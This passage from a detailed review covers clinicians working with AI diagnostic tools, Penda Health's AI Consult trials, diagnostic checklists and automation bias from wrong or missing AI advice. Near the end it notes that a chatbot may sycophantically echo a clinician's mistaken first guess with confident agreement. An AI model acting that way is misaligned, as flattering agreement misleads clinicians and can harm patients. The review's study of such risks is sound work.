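| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, diagnosis | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The last figure for CORA was calculated from the trial's published counts. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the difference between the assisted clinicians and the AI alone was small enough that it could be due to chance.

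Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, used a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, and more realistic cases. They adapted the cases from 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. They asked 101 generalist physicians to write treatment plans for six cases each, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions as helpful or harmful, and an automated grader scored each plan against those ratings.

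Physicians did better with AI but still scored below the leading models alone. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with the chatbot and left many of its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to them, their scores would have risen above the model's, which means their own plans included useful steps that the model had missed.

The scoring probably exaggerates the models' lead somewhat. It penalised every omission, including missing patient advice or follow-up, and the grader often counted a step as missing if the plan only implied it. A busy doctor who writes a short plan therefore loses points for steps they might take anyway. The models were also not safe to follow blindly. Depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and most of these errors were omissions.

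### Where clinician, model and pair now stand

On written cases, clinicians now usually do better with a good language model than without one, and the model alone usually does at least as well as the two together. Sánchez concluded in October 2026 that AI had not improved open-ended diagnostic reasoning. But Sánchez relied on the first Goh trial alone and did not accept preprints as evidence, and the later trials make that conclusion out of date.

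The pattern also appears outside medicine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in many fields. People working with AI generally did better than people alone but slightly worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, especially in decision-making tasks.

There are exceptions. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students. Students with GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, made the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without it. The students with GPT-4o also did better than the model alone.

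Models have also done well on more practical tasks. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports a Harvard-led study in which o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched or outperformed physicians at emergency triage, choosing tests and managing cases. But a written case leaves out part of the job, because somebody has already asked the patient the right questions, examined them and decided which details to write down.

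### How AI Consult works in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health has tested a language model during real visits. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship, and often work without a doctor to consult. Penda's first tool gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda made the checks automatic in the second version, AI Consult.

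The software runs in the background while the clinical officer fills in the record. Each time the officer finishes a key section, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescription, the system sends the record so far to GPT-4o, along with a summary of local guidelines. The reply takes about three seconds and has one of three colours:

- Green means no concern, and a tick appears.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the officer can open the message or ignore it.
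- Red means a possible serious error. A message interrupts the officer, who has to acknowledge it before continuing but can keep the original decision.

A red alert might flag an unnecessary antibiotic or unrecorded vital signs. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who credits the tool with helping her find signs of a heart defect in an infant she said she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist later confirmed the diagnosis.

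In early tests, small gaps in the patient's history triggered too many red alerts, so Penda's team adjusted the threshold to make the tool more lenient.

### What Penda's first study found

Between January and April 2025, Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, with 57 clinicians in the AI group and 49 in the comparison group. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from.

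Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. History-taking errors fell by 32%. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it, and the difference was greatest when the tool had run many checks.

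The benefit depended on the rollout as well as the software. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left almost as many red alerts unresolved as the comparison group, for whom the tool ran without showing its alerts. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors that month were also small enough to be due to chance. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

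In the AI group, the share of visits in which a first check produced a red alert also fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while in the comparison group it stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, since the first check on a section comes before any feedback on it. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the clinicians had become better at working without the tool. They knew it was checking their notes, and they may have learned partly how to write notes that would pass.

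The error counts have a similar weakness, because the reviewers judged the written record and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, which could make the same care look better. Pairs of reviewers who rated the same visit agreed only moderately more often than expected by chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

Patients' reports showed no clear difference between the groups. About a week after the visit, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group said they weren't feeling better, but Penda had this information for only about four in ten patients. Penda's safety reports identified no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. They included the death of an infant for whom red alerts had recommended oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts, because they did not yet display reliably.

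### The randomised trial that followed

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes began four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, judged by experts.

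Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The two groups were spread unevenly across clinics, and after adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (95% confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher). A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't rule out a small one. Treatment rarely failed, and the researchers estimated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare outcomes such as death or hospital admission.

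The records again looked better with AI in a review of 2,000 visits. The odds that a clinical officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But there was no clear difference on several tasks, including prescribing antibiotics correctly and diagnosing high blood pressure. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool may not always add the three minutes seen in the first study.

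Clinical officers often didn't act fully on good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. The officers followed 20% completely and 57% in part, and ignored 23%.

Some features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. Officers in the two groups worked side by side and could share what they learned, and some in the control group may have used AI Consult during the first study. Penda's clinics also already had unusually good quality checks. Still, only the notes have clearly improved so far, and better notes do not necessarily mean healthier patients.

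### Does support help most when its output is cheap to check?

Much of this evidence fits Sánchez's idea that cues help more than conclusions because they are easier to check. Clinicians can quickly inspect marks on a mammogram or colonoscopy video, and detection usually rises. A sepsis score gives staff little to inspect, and GPT-4 barely helped in the first Goh trial. AI Consult falls in between, since many of its alerts name a specific problem that a clinician can check against the record.

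But these tools also differ in accuracy, in how often they interrupt and in how skilled their users are. A better test is to give clinicians advice in different forms, as *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* did with radiology cases. Compared with no advice, a standard answer raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but both differences could be due to chance. A longer list gives a doctor more options but may not give any reason to choose between them.

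CORA's citations are meant to make its answers easier to check, so they offer a more direct test. When CORA was right, physicians who had been wrong switched to the correct answer 77% of the time if at least one source seemed to support it, but only 34% of the time if none did. Apparent support also made wrong advice more persuasive. Physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in only 8 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when none did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the quality of the sources at random, so part of the difference may reflect how plausible the answers were.

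A quick check is therefore useful only if it tests whether the software is right about this patient. An endoscopist who inspects a patch of bowel gets new evidence about that patch, whereas a clinician who reads a citation learns that a source appears to agree with the software, but the source may be about a different kind of patient.

Other results suggest that the effort of checking isn't always the main obstacle. Penda's clinicians could have confirmed a missing vital sign in seconds, yet at first they left many red alerts unresolved, and this improved only after coaching. The rheumatology students were probably the least able to check a diagnosis, but they gained the most. They had so much to learn that accepting the model's answers usually improved their own, whereas an experienced physician who did the same would risk replacing more correct judgements with wrong ones.

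## Do checklists reduce missed steps and missed diagnoses?

A checklist can make sure that staff carry out steps everyone agrees on, such as confirming which knee the surgeon will operate on, or it can help them make a better judgement, such as what is causing a patient's breathlessness. Surgical teams and intensive care units use checklists mainly for the first purpose. *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors* (Ely, Graber and Croskerry, 2011) proposed using them to improve diagnosis, noting that airline pilots and nuclear plant operators had reduced their errors with checklists.

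### Checklists in surgery and intensive care

The best-known medical checklist is the Surgical Safety Checklist, which the World Health Organization (WHO) launched in 2008. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud, some before the anaesthetic, some before the first cut and the rest before the patient leaves the operating theatre. They confirm details such as the patient's identity, any allergies and the number of sponges used.

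In a study published in 2009, Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in countries from Tanzania to the United States. They compared patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced it with those treated afterwards. Complications fell from 11% to 7%, as *Evaluating Surgical Safety and Quality Assurance* reports, and deaths fell by almost half. Compliance with standards of care improved by 65%, according to *Mortality audit in general surgery unit and lessons learned*.

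A larger study by Urbach and colleagues (2014) was less encouraging. It compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, from the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a surgical checklist. The complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither this difference nor the small fall in deaths was statistically significant.

Both studies compared hospitals with their own past performance. A Brazilian cluster-randomised trial published in 2016 had a stronger design, because researchers randomly assigned whole intensive care units, 118 in all, to either a checklist programme or usual care. In the checklist units, staff went through a list on daily rounds, set goals for each patient and received reminders to act on them.

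| Study | Design | Deaths without the checklist | Deaths with the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO checklist, 8 hospitals | Before and after | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Ontario, 101 hospitals | Before and after | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Brazil, 118 intensive care units | Cluster-randomised | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The Brazilian figures show no clear difference in deaths after adjustment, although the unadjusted figures seem to favour the checklist. The adjusted odds of death were 2% higher with the checklist, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 18% lower to 26% higher. The programme did change what staff did. For example, they avoided heavy sedation more often. So a checklist can help staff complete steps without having a measurable effect on survival.

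### Why the surgical results differ

Before the checklist was introduced, patients in the first WHO study were about twice as likely to die as patients in Ontario, so some hospitals had more room to improve. *Pooled analysis of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist use and mortality*, which covers many countries, found lower mortality where teams reported using the checklist. The absolute difference was largest in emergency surgery in poorer countries, where more patients die. However, that study was not randomized. Teams may have skipped the checklist for the patients in most immediate danger, which would make it look more effective than it is.

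Surgery may also have been getting safer for other reasons, and a before-and-after study without a comparison group cannot separate those improvements from the checklist's effect. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a Scottish study that had a comparison group. Ramsay and colleagues used the records of more than five million hospital admissions between 2000 and 2014, and found that the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in deaths among surgical patients. Before the checklist, the death rate among surgical patients was falling by 0.003 percentage points a year. It fell by 0.069 points a year while hospitals were introducing the checklist and by 0.019 points a year afterwards. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement.

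A general improvement in hospital care therefore cannot easily explain the Scottish result. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so other parts of the programme may have contributed to it.

How a hospital introduces a checklist probably matters too. Ontario's government required hospitals to report how often they used the checklist, which encourages teams to tick the boxes, but a team can tick all 19 without stopping to talk. Three months may also be too short for a team to change how it works. Similarly, Penda Health's clinicians resolved more red alerts once they had coaching.

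### A content checklist and a process checklist

Diagnosis is harder to turn into a checklist, because the right steps depend on what is wrong with the patient. Designers have tried content checklists, which name what to check, and process checklists, which prompt the clinician to think again.

Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer (2013), in *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions*, tested a content checklist for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity. It has five items:

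1. Calculate the heart rate.
2. Scan the entire strip to confirm the rhythm.
3. Consider whether each chamber of the heart, one at a time, is enlarged.
4. Look for signs of poor blood supply, recent or old, in the Q waves and the ST segment (or a tall R wave in lead V1).
5. Check three intervals, called PR, QRS and QT.

The process checklist SLOW takes its name from the first letters of its four prompts, which AHRQ sets out:

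- **S**ure about that? Why?
- **L**ook at the data. What is lacking? Does it all link together?
- **O**pposite: what if the opposite is true?
- **W**orst case scenario: what else could this be?

A doctor can answer every item on the ECG list by looking at a particular feature of the tracing. A doctor can use the SLOW prompts with any patient, but has to work out what to look at.

### Experiments with electrocardiograms

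Sibbald and colleagues gave their ECG checklist to 15 cardiology fellows, who are doctors completing specialist training. Each had 8 to 11 years of experience reading ECGs. They first read 12 difficult ECGs in their usual way, then checked six of those readings without the checklist and the other six with it.

When the fellows checked their ECG readings without the checklist, they removed a net total of only 3 of 148 errors. With the checklist, they removed 26 of 134, or 19%, which is about one error for every three or four ECGs. Everyone did the unaided check first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison.

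Later reviewers have repeated a more dramatic figure from the same experiment, a fall in errors from 279 to 70. This exaggerates the benefit because the 279 errors came from about 270 readings and checks and the 70 from about 180, so the 19% correction rate is a fairer measure.

*Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues, 2015) reports a second experiment, in which researchers tracked the eye movements of 16 cardiology residents. Each resident read 12 ECGs, then checked half of them with the checklist and half with only an instruction to check the interpretation, in random order. The residents corrected 0.27 errors per ECG with the checklist and 0.04 with only the instruction.

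Eye tracking showed that they spent 32 seconds on each check with the list and 21 without it. With the list, their eyes stopped at 88 points on the tracing instead of 52, and they looked at 65% of its 12 sections instead of 55%. They also made more small eye movements within a section, as someone would when inspecting a wave closely. Some of the benefit may have come simply from the extra 11 seconds, since the experiment did not hold time constant.

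A third experiment did not confirm these results. Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019), in *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*, divided 61 doctors in training into three groups. One checked its readings with a content checklist and another with a process checklist about common biases. The third, a control group, received only a general instruction to check carefully. All three groups made similar numbers of errors.

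The doctors in that experiment revised only 97 of 1,220 readings, and the revised readings contained as many errors on average as the originals. The checklist may have helped less than in the two earlier experiments because the ECGs were easier. The experienced doctors made 0.60 errors per ECG, compared with 1.58 among the fellows in the first experiment, so there were fewer errors to catch with a checklist. The two earlier experiments, each with 16 participants or fewer, may also have overstated the effect.

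### Trials of general prompts

The argument for process checklists is that many diagnostic errors come from bias, so reminding doctors of their biases should prevent some errors. For example, a doctor may settle on the first plausible explanation and look only for evidence that supports it.

*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested the idea with SLOW. Doctors and medical students answered ten short online cases, each designed to trigger a particular bias. Half of them had to work through the SLOW prompts after each case before they could continue. The group using SLOW answered an average of 2.8 cases correctly, compared with 3.1 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

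The trial was weaker than its recruitment of 300 people suggests. Most gave up or rushed through the cases, leaving 76 for the analysis when the researchers had wanted about 168. Participants given SLOW took about the same time as the others, so they may not have slowed down. Still, a large benefit is unlikely, because the upper end of the confidence interval is a gain of only about half a case in ten.

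In separate interviews, O'Sullivan and Schofield asked 20 doctors and students to think aloud as they solved the cases, most of them using SLOW. The participants liked the tool and felt it made them more accurate and thoughtful. Some also made safer plans for the patient, even when their diagnosis stayed wrong. The trial's scoring would have missed this benefit, but the interviews also show that users' approval is a poor guide to whether a checklist improves accuracy.

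The 2019 ECG experiment gave the process checklist an especially good chance to work. The researchers wrote misleading patient histories for half of the ECGs, such as a request to rule out a rhythm disorder that the patient did not have. They also taught the process group about the biases these cases would trigger. Doctors made more errors on the misleading cases, but those with the process checklist were misled as often as the others.

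One general checklist, TWED, has had a positive result. It prompts the doctor to consider any threat to life or limb, whether the diagnosis is wrong, the evidence, and "dispositional" factors such as tiredness or a chaotic ward. *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error* (Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues) reports that users scored 18.5 out of 50 on five cases, compared with 12.5 for those without the checklist. A similar study with ten cases later found no improvement.

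### Lists of possible diagnoses

Another kind of content checklist lists possible causes of a symptom. It suits cases where clinicians fail to consider the right diagnosis, a failure that Marx and colleagues found in many of the diagnostic errors in their Swiss hospitals.

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested how a checklist affects diagnosis when it includes the right answer and when it does not. Ninety medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. They could order any of 30 tests on a computer, including X-rays and heart sounds. One group only gave a diagnosis, a second also had to write down every diagnosis they considered, and a third did the same using a list of 17 possible causes. For each student in the third group, the list included the right diagnosis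 in three cases and omitted it in the other three.

| What the students had | Right final diagnosis | Average time per case | Average confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 49% | 2 min 59 s | 59 |
| A prompt to write down alternatives | 53% | 3 min 28 s | 65 |
| The prompt and a list with the right diagnosis | 75% | 3 min 52 s | 73 |
| The prompt and a list without it | 43% | 4 min 20 s | 68 |

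Only the list that contained the right diagnosis clearly raised accuracy. Students scored slightly lower with the incomplete list, even though the researchers had warned them that the right diagnosis might be missing, but this difference could be due to chance. A real checklist for breathlessness would leave out the right diagnosis far less than half the time, but it would be most likely to omit rare diseases, which doctors are also more likely to forget.

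In an experiment, Shimizu and colleagues compared medical students' first impressions with their conclusions after using a checklist. According to AHRQ, a list of possible diagnoses helped the students in difficult cases, but checklists reduced their accuracy in easy ones. A general checklist about bias did not help in either kind of case. In easy cases a student's first idea is usually right, so a list can add little and may lead the student to abandon the correct answer.

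These experiments used simulated or written cases. AHRQ's *Content-Specific Checklists* includes a small trial by Ely and Graber in which doctors used such lists with real patients. Fourteen doctors at an American emergency department and a same-day clinic saw 100 patients. After examining a patient, doctors in the checklist group read aloud a list of possible causes of the main symptom, usually with the patient listening. The lists had 22 diagnoses on average, and symbols marked the ones that doctors often miss or must not miss.

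A month later, the researchers checked each diagnosis against the patient's records or by phone. The average error rate was 11.2% for doctors with the checklists and 17.8% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Detecting a fall in errors from 20% to 10% would have taken about 230 patients in each group.

Doctors with the lists considered more diagnoses, 6.5 per patient compared with 3.4. But only one doctor replaced a wrong diagnosis with the right one because of a list. That doctor had blamed a patient's swollen legs on kidney failure, then saw medication on the list and reconsidered. The swelling went away after the patient stopped taking two drugs.

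Some evidence from hospital records is more favourable. Al-Khafaji and colleagues describe a study of a checklist for abdominal pain. In one group of patients, diagnostic accuracy was 94.8% with the checklist and 82% without it. In another group, it was 95.3% with the checklist and 86% without it. The study looked back at past cases and was not randomised, so the doctors or patients may have differed in other ways between cases with and without the checklist.

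### What the reviews found

*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), a meta-analysis by Staal and colleagues, gives the best overall estimate. It covers 29 controlled experiments in which 2,732 doctors and students took part, testing checklists and other reasoning aids that clinicians could use at work. After excluding three studies that gave participants training with the tool, Staal and colleagues found a small average improvement of 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, an average clinician with a tool would do better than about 58% of clinicians without one.

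The meta-analysis found no significant differences between subgroups of studies, so it does not confirm that content checklists work better than process checklists. It also does not show how much real patients would benefit, because researchers usually choose difficult cases for experiments.

Al-Khafaji and colleagues (2022) reviewed the content of checklists and found 30 articles describing 25 different checklists, but only 14 studies that measured an effect on diagnosis. Seven found an improvement, six found none and one had mixed results. Only two of the six randomised trials found an improvement, a smaller share than among the other studies.

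The reviewers then separated checklists that set the clinician tasks, such as measuring an interval on an ECG, from those that addressed thinking. Five of the seven studies of task checklists found fewer errors, compared with four of the ten studies of checklists aimed at thinking. (Some checklists did both and counted twice.)

This comparison is weaker than it looks because three of the five successful studies tested the same ECG checklist, and a fourth came from the same research group. The reviewers also grouped lists of possible diagnoses with general prompts about bias as aids to thinking, so their two categories do not match the distinction between content and process. AHRQ compares content with process and considers content checklists more promising, but calls the evidence thin.

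### Checklists, viewing orders and structured reports for images

Radiologists seem well placed to benefit from checklists, since a chest X-ray always shows the same parts of the body. But the results of using a checklist depend on who is reading the X-ray.

Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, made a checklist of common pitfalls and commonly missed diagnoses, organized by region of the chest X-ray. For the pleura, the lining around the lungs, it listed thickening, fluid, trapped air, and air and fluid together. Twenty medical students read 18 X-rays with the checklist, and another 20 read them without it.

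On X-rays with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50.1% of the abnormalities, compared with 41.9% for students without it. That is about one more abnormality found for every four of these X-rays. The checklist made no clear difference on X-rays with one abnormality or none, but there were only five of those.

Experienced readers have not gained in the same way. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, wanted to prevent "satisfaction of search" errors, in which readers can miss an abnormality after finding a first one. They had found in an earlier experiment that readers avoided these errors when they described aloud where they were looking. The researchers suspected that these readers had made up an informal checklist, so they gave 20 new readers a formal one and showed them the same X-rays.

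Adding a lung nodule to an X-ray did not make the readers who used a checklist miss more of the other abnormalities. But they were worse at detecting those abnormalities overall than the readers who had described their search, with an area under the curve of 0.68 compared with 0.75. The two groups took part in separate experiments, so the readers themselves may have differed. Berbaum and colleagues suggest that radiologists can keep their own way of looking when they describe their search, but have to follow someone else's when they use a checklist.

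Another possible reason was that readers had to look away from the X-ray to consult the list. *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2016) tested a spoken checklist, which avoided this problem. Twenty radiologists read 64 chest X-rays twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Even with the spoken checklist, the nodule made them much more reluctant to report other abnormalities.

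Many textbooks recommend a fixed viewing order instead, such as windpipe first, then heart, then lungs. In theory, a fixed order makes the reader look at the whole image and so miss less. Kok, Jarodzka and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic viewing in radiology*, used eye tracking to test whether a fixed order leads readers to look at more of the image, and whether looking at more of it means they miss less.

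Researchers first compared students, residents and radiologists on five normal chest X-rays. The radiologists followed a more consistent order than the students, but looked directly at less of the image (50% compared with 63%) and took half as long. They still recognised normal X-rays at least as well. Experts' accuracy therefore doesn't depend on looking directly at every area, perhaps because they can take in some areas with peripheral vision.

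The researchers then taught 75 second-year students to read X-rays in one of three ways. Some learned to follow a fixed order, some learned to cover the whole image in any order, and the rest learned to look at whatever drew their attention. On a test, the fixed-order group did no better than the group that followed its attention, and the whole-image group did worse than both. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* describes another study in which systematic training led students to inspect more of the image but did not improve their readings.

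A structured report works more like a surgical checklist, because the radiologist fills in a template with a field for each item. In *Structured Reporting in Neuroradiology*, a small study of patients with newly diagnosed brain tumours, each of 12 standard tumour details was missing from 7% to 46% of ordinary free-text reports, depending on the detail. The structured reports were much more complete and took just under eight minutes each.

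Yet the expert who completed the templates missed a tumour on a nerve from the inner ear, a bulging artery and a small stroke, although the template asked about tumours, blood vessels and signs of stroke. Requiring a radiologist to report on the arteries cannot ensure that they see a bulge in one. The free-text reports also described the tumour's texture more clearly, which had no field in the template.

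Other research also focuses on the report. *Structured reporting in radiology*, a systematic review, found 63 studies that were too varied to combine. In one, a template for pancreatic cancer scans reduced missing details and increased agreement between readers. This can be very useful for planning surgery, but a radiologist may have noticed a detail and left it out of the report.

### Why naming the item can help more than a prompt to think again

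Doctors who have made an error usually do not know it. When asked "Are you sure?", they therefore tend to say yes or go back over the same facts with the same knowledge. A doctor who has forgotten that a drug can cause swollen legs may not remember it by thinking harder about kidney failure, but seeing the word "medication" on a list can bring it to mind.

In the Berlin experiment, students with only the prompt wrote down the right diagnosis in 69% of cases, compared with 89% when the list contained it. A list can help students think of a diagnosis they would have missed, but it helps much less with judging whether that diagnosis is correct. Students who had considered the right diagnosis did not always choose it as their final answer. Their final answers were right in 53% of cases with the prompt and 75% with the complete list.

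A specific item can also prompt the clinician to re-examine the patient or the image. In another experiment by Sibbald's group, residents examined a heart on a simulator, then used a checklist to review their diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, according to AHRQ, but the checklist helped only if the residents could examine the simulator again. This matches the eye-tracking results, in which the ECG checklist led residents to look more closely at the tracing.

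The approach depends on knowing in advance what to look for. Sibbald and colleagues point out that it suits an ECG or a chest X-ray, where the important features are always the same, but not a clinic visit for general tiredness, where almost anything might matter. AHRQ notes that checklists may also help beginners more than experts, which would fit the contrast between Kok's students and Berbaum's experienced readers.

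### What checklists cost

The clearest drawback of checklists is the time they take. The cardiology fellows took 63 seconds to check an ECG with the list and 35 seconds without it. At that rate, a department that reads 200 ECGs a day would need about an hour and a half more each day. The doctors in Ely and Graber's study took 80 seconds on average to read out a list of diagnoses, and in Berlin the lists added about a minute to cases that otherwise took three.

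There is little sign so far that longer lists of possible diagnoses lead to more tests. Students in Berlin ordered about 23 tests per case with a list and 24 with no help. In Ely and Graber's trial, the checklists led to one extra blood test among 53 patients. Doctors in a busy clinic who fear being sued might respond differently.

False positives are harder to assess, because most experiments include few healthy patients. In Kok and colleagues' experiment, students with the checklist were no more likely than the others to report an abnormality on a normal X-ray, but the test had only two normal X-rays. *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists* tested lists of criteria for mental disorders on written cases. The lists helped therapists avoid false diagnoses but also led them to miss more disorders. A list that requires every criterion to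 be met makes a diagnosis harder to reach, whereas a list of possible causes suggests more diagnoses to consider.

A checklist can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In the Berlin study, students' confidence rose by about ten points on a scale of 10 to 100 whether or not the list contained the right diagnosis. Students with the incomplete list took longer and were more confident than students with no help, but they misdiagnosed 57% of cases.

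## What happens when the software is wrong or silent?

Decision support software, like an incomplete checklist, can mislead its user. The user can act on a wrong suggestion (an error of commission) or fail to act because an alert is missing (an error of omission).

Researchers usually study these errors by choosing cases they know the software gets wrong, so the software errs far more often in the experiments than in everyday work. The experiments can show whether clinicians are susceptible, but not how often patients are affected.

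### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI system. In fact the researchers had chosen its suggestions. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

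| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives the radiologists' years of experience. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale, an error that can send a healthy woman for unnecessary tests.

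The radiologists saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the 80% is their accuracy when the suggestion was correct. Their unaided accuracy might have been lower, in which case the harm from a wrong suggestion is smaller than the gap in the table. The software was also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than software in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. But the high error rate may also have made some radiologists more cautious, since they have less reason to expect an error when errors are rare.

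*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in a simulation with 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using language models and evaluating their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them saw the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

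Physicians with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. The second group still had good advice on half of its cases, so the loss on the other half was probably larger than these averages suggest. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

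The course evidently did not fully protect these physicians from flawed advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group without AI, so it does not show whether physicians given the flawed advice did worse than they would have without AI.

People are similarly vulnerable to bad advice from colleagues. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues labelled the same incorrect advice as coming either from an AI system or from a human expert. Sánchez reports that the advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Distrust of AI did not seem to help. Specialists in the experiment rated the advice as poorer when it carried the AI label, according to *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up that used the same materials.

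A chatbot can also repeat a clinician's error. A doctor who mentions a mistaken first guess may steer the model towards it, then take the model's confident agreement as confirmation. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes this as a possibility, and suggests that clinician and model should each record a preliminary judgement before the clinician mentions a candidate diagnosis.

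### Cancers the software did not flag

Errors of omission are harder for clinicians to guard against because the screen shows nothing to question. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied these errors with ten mammogram readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes, and six weeks later read the same 60 with Lunit, a commercial program that marks suspicious areas and scores each one out of 100.

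The researchers deliberately included many cases that the program had got wrong. It had missed the cancer in 14 cases, put false marks on the mammograms of 14 healthy women, and been right about the other 32.

The readers' median sensitivity on the 14 cancers that the software missed was 71% without the software and 39% with it. Their eyes also paused slightly less often on these cases when they used it, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort. But a 6% drop in the rate of pauses seems too small to explain the large loss of sensitivity. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and judged it harmless because the software hadn't marked it.

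The readers coped better with false marks. Their specificity on the falsely marked mammograms was low in both rounds but rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms, on which the software placed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read without AI, but only two did with it. A low score may have reassured them about an area that looked suspicious.

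Both changes could also have occurred simply because readers had become more reluctant to recall women by the second round. Such readers would find fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms with or without the software. The unaided round always came first, so the study cannot rule this out. The readers also had little experience of working with AI and used only one product.

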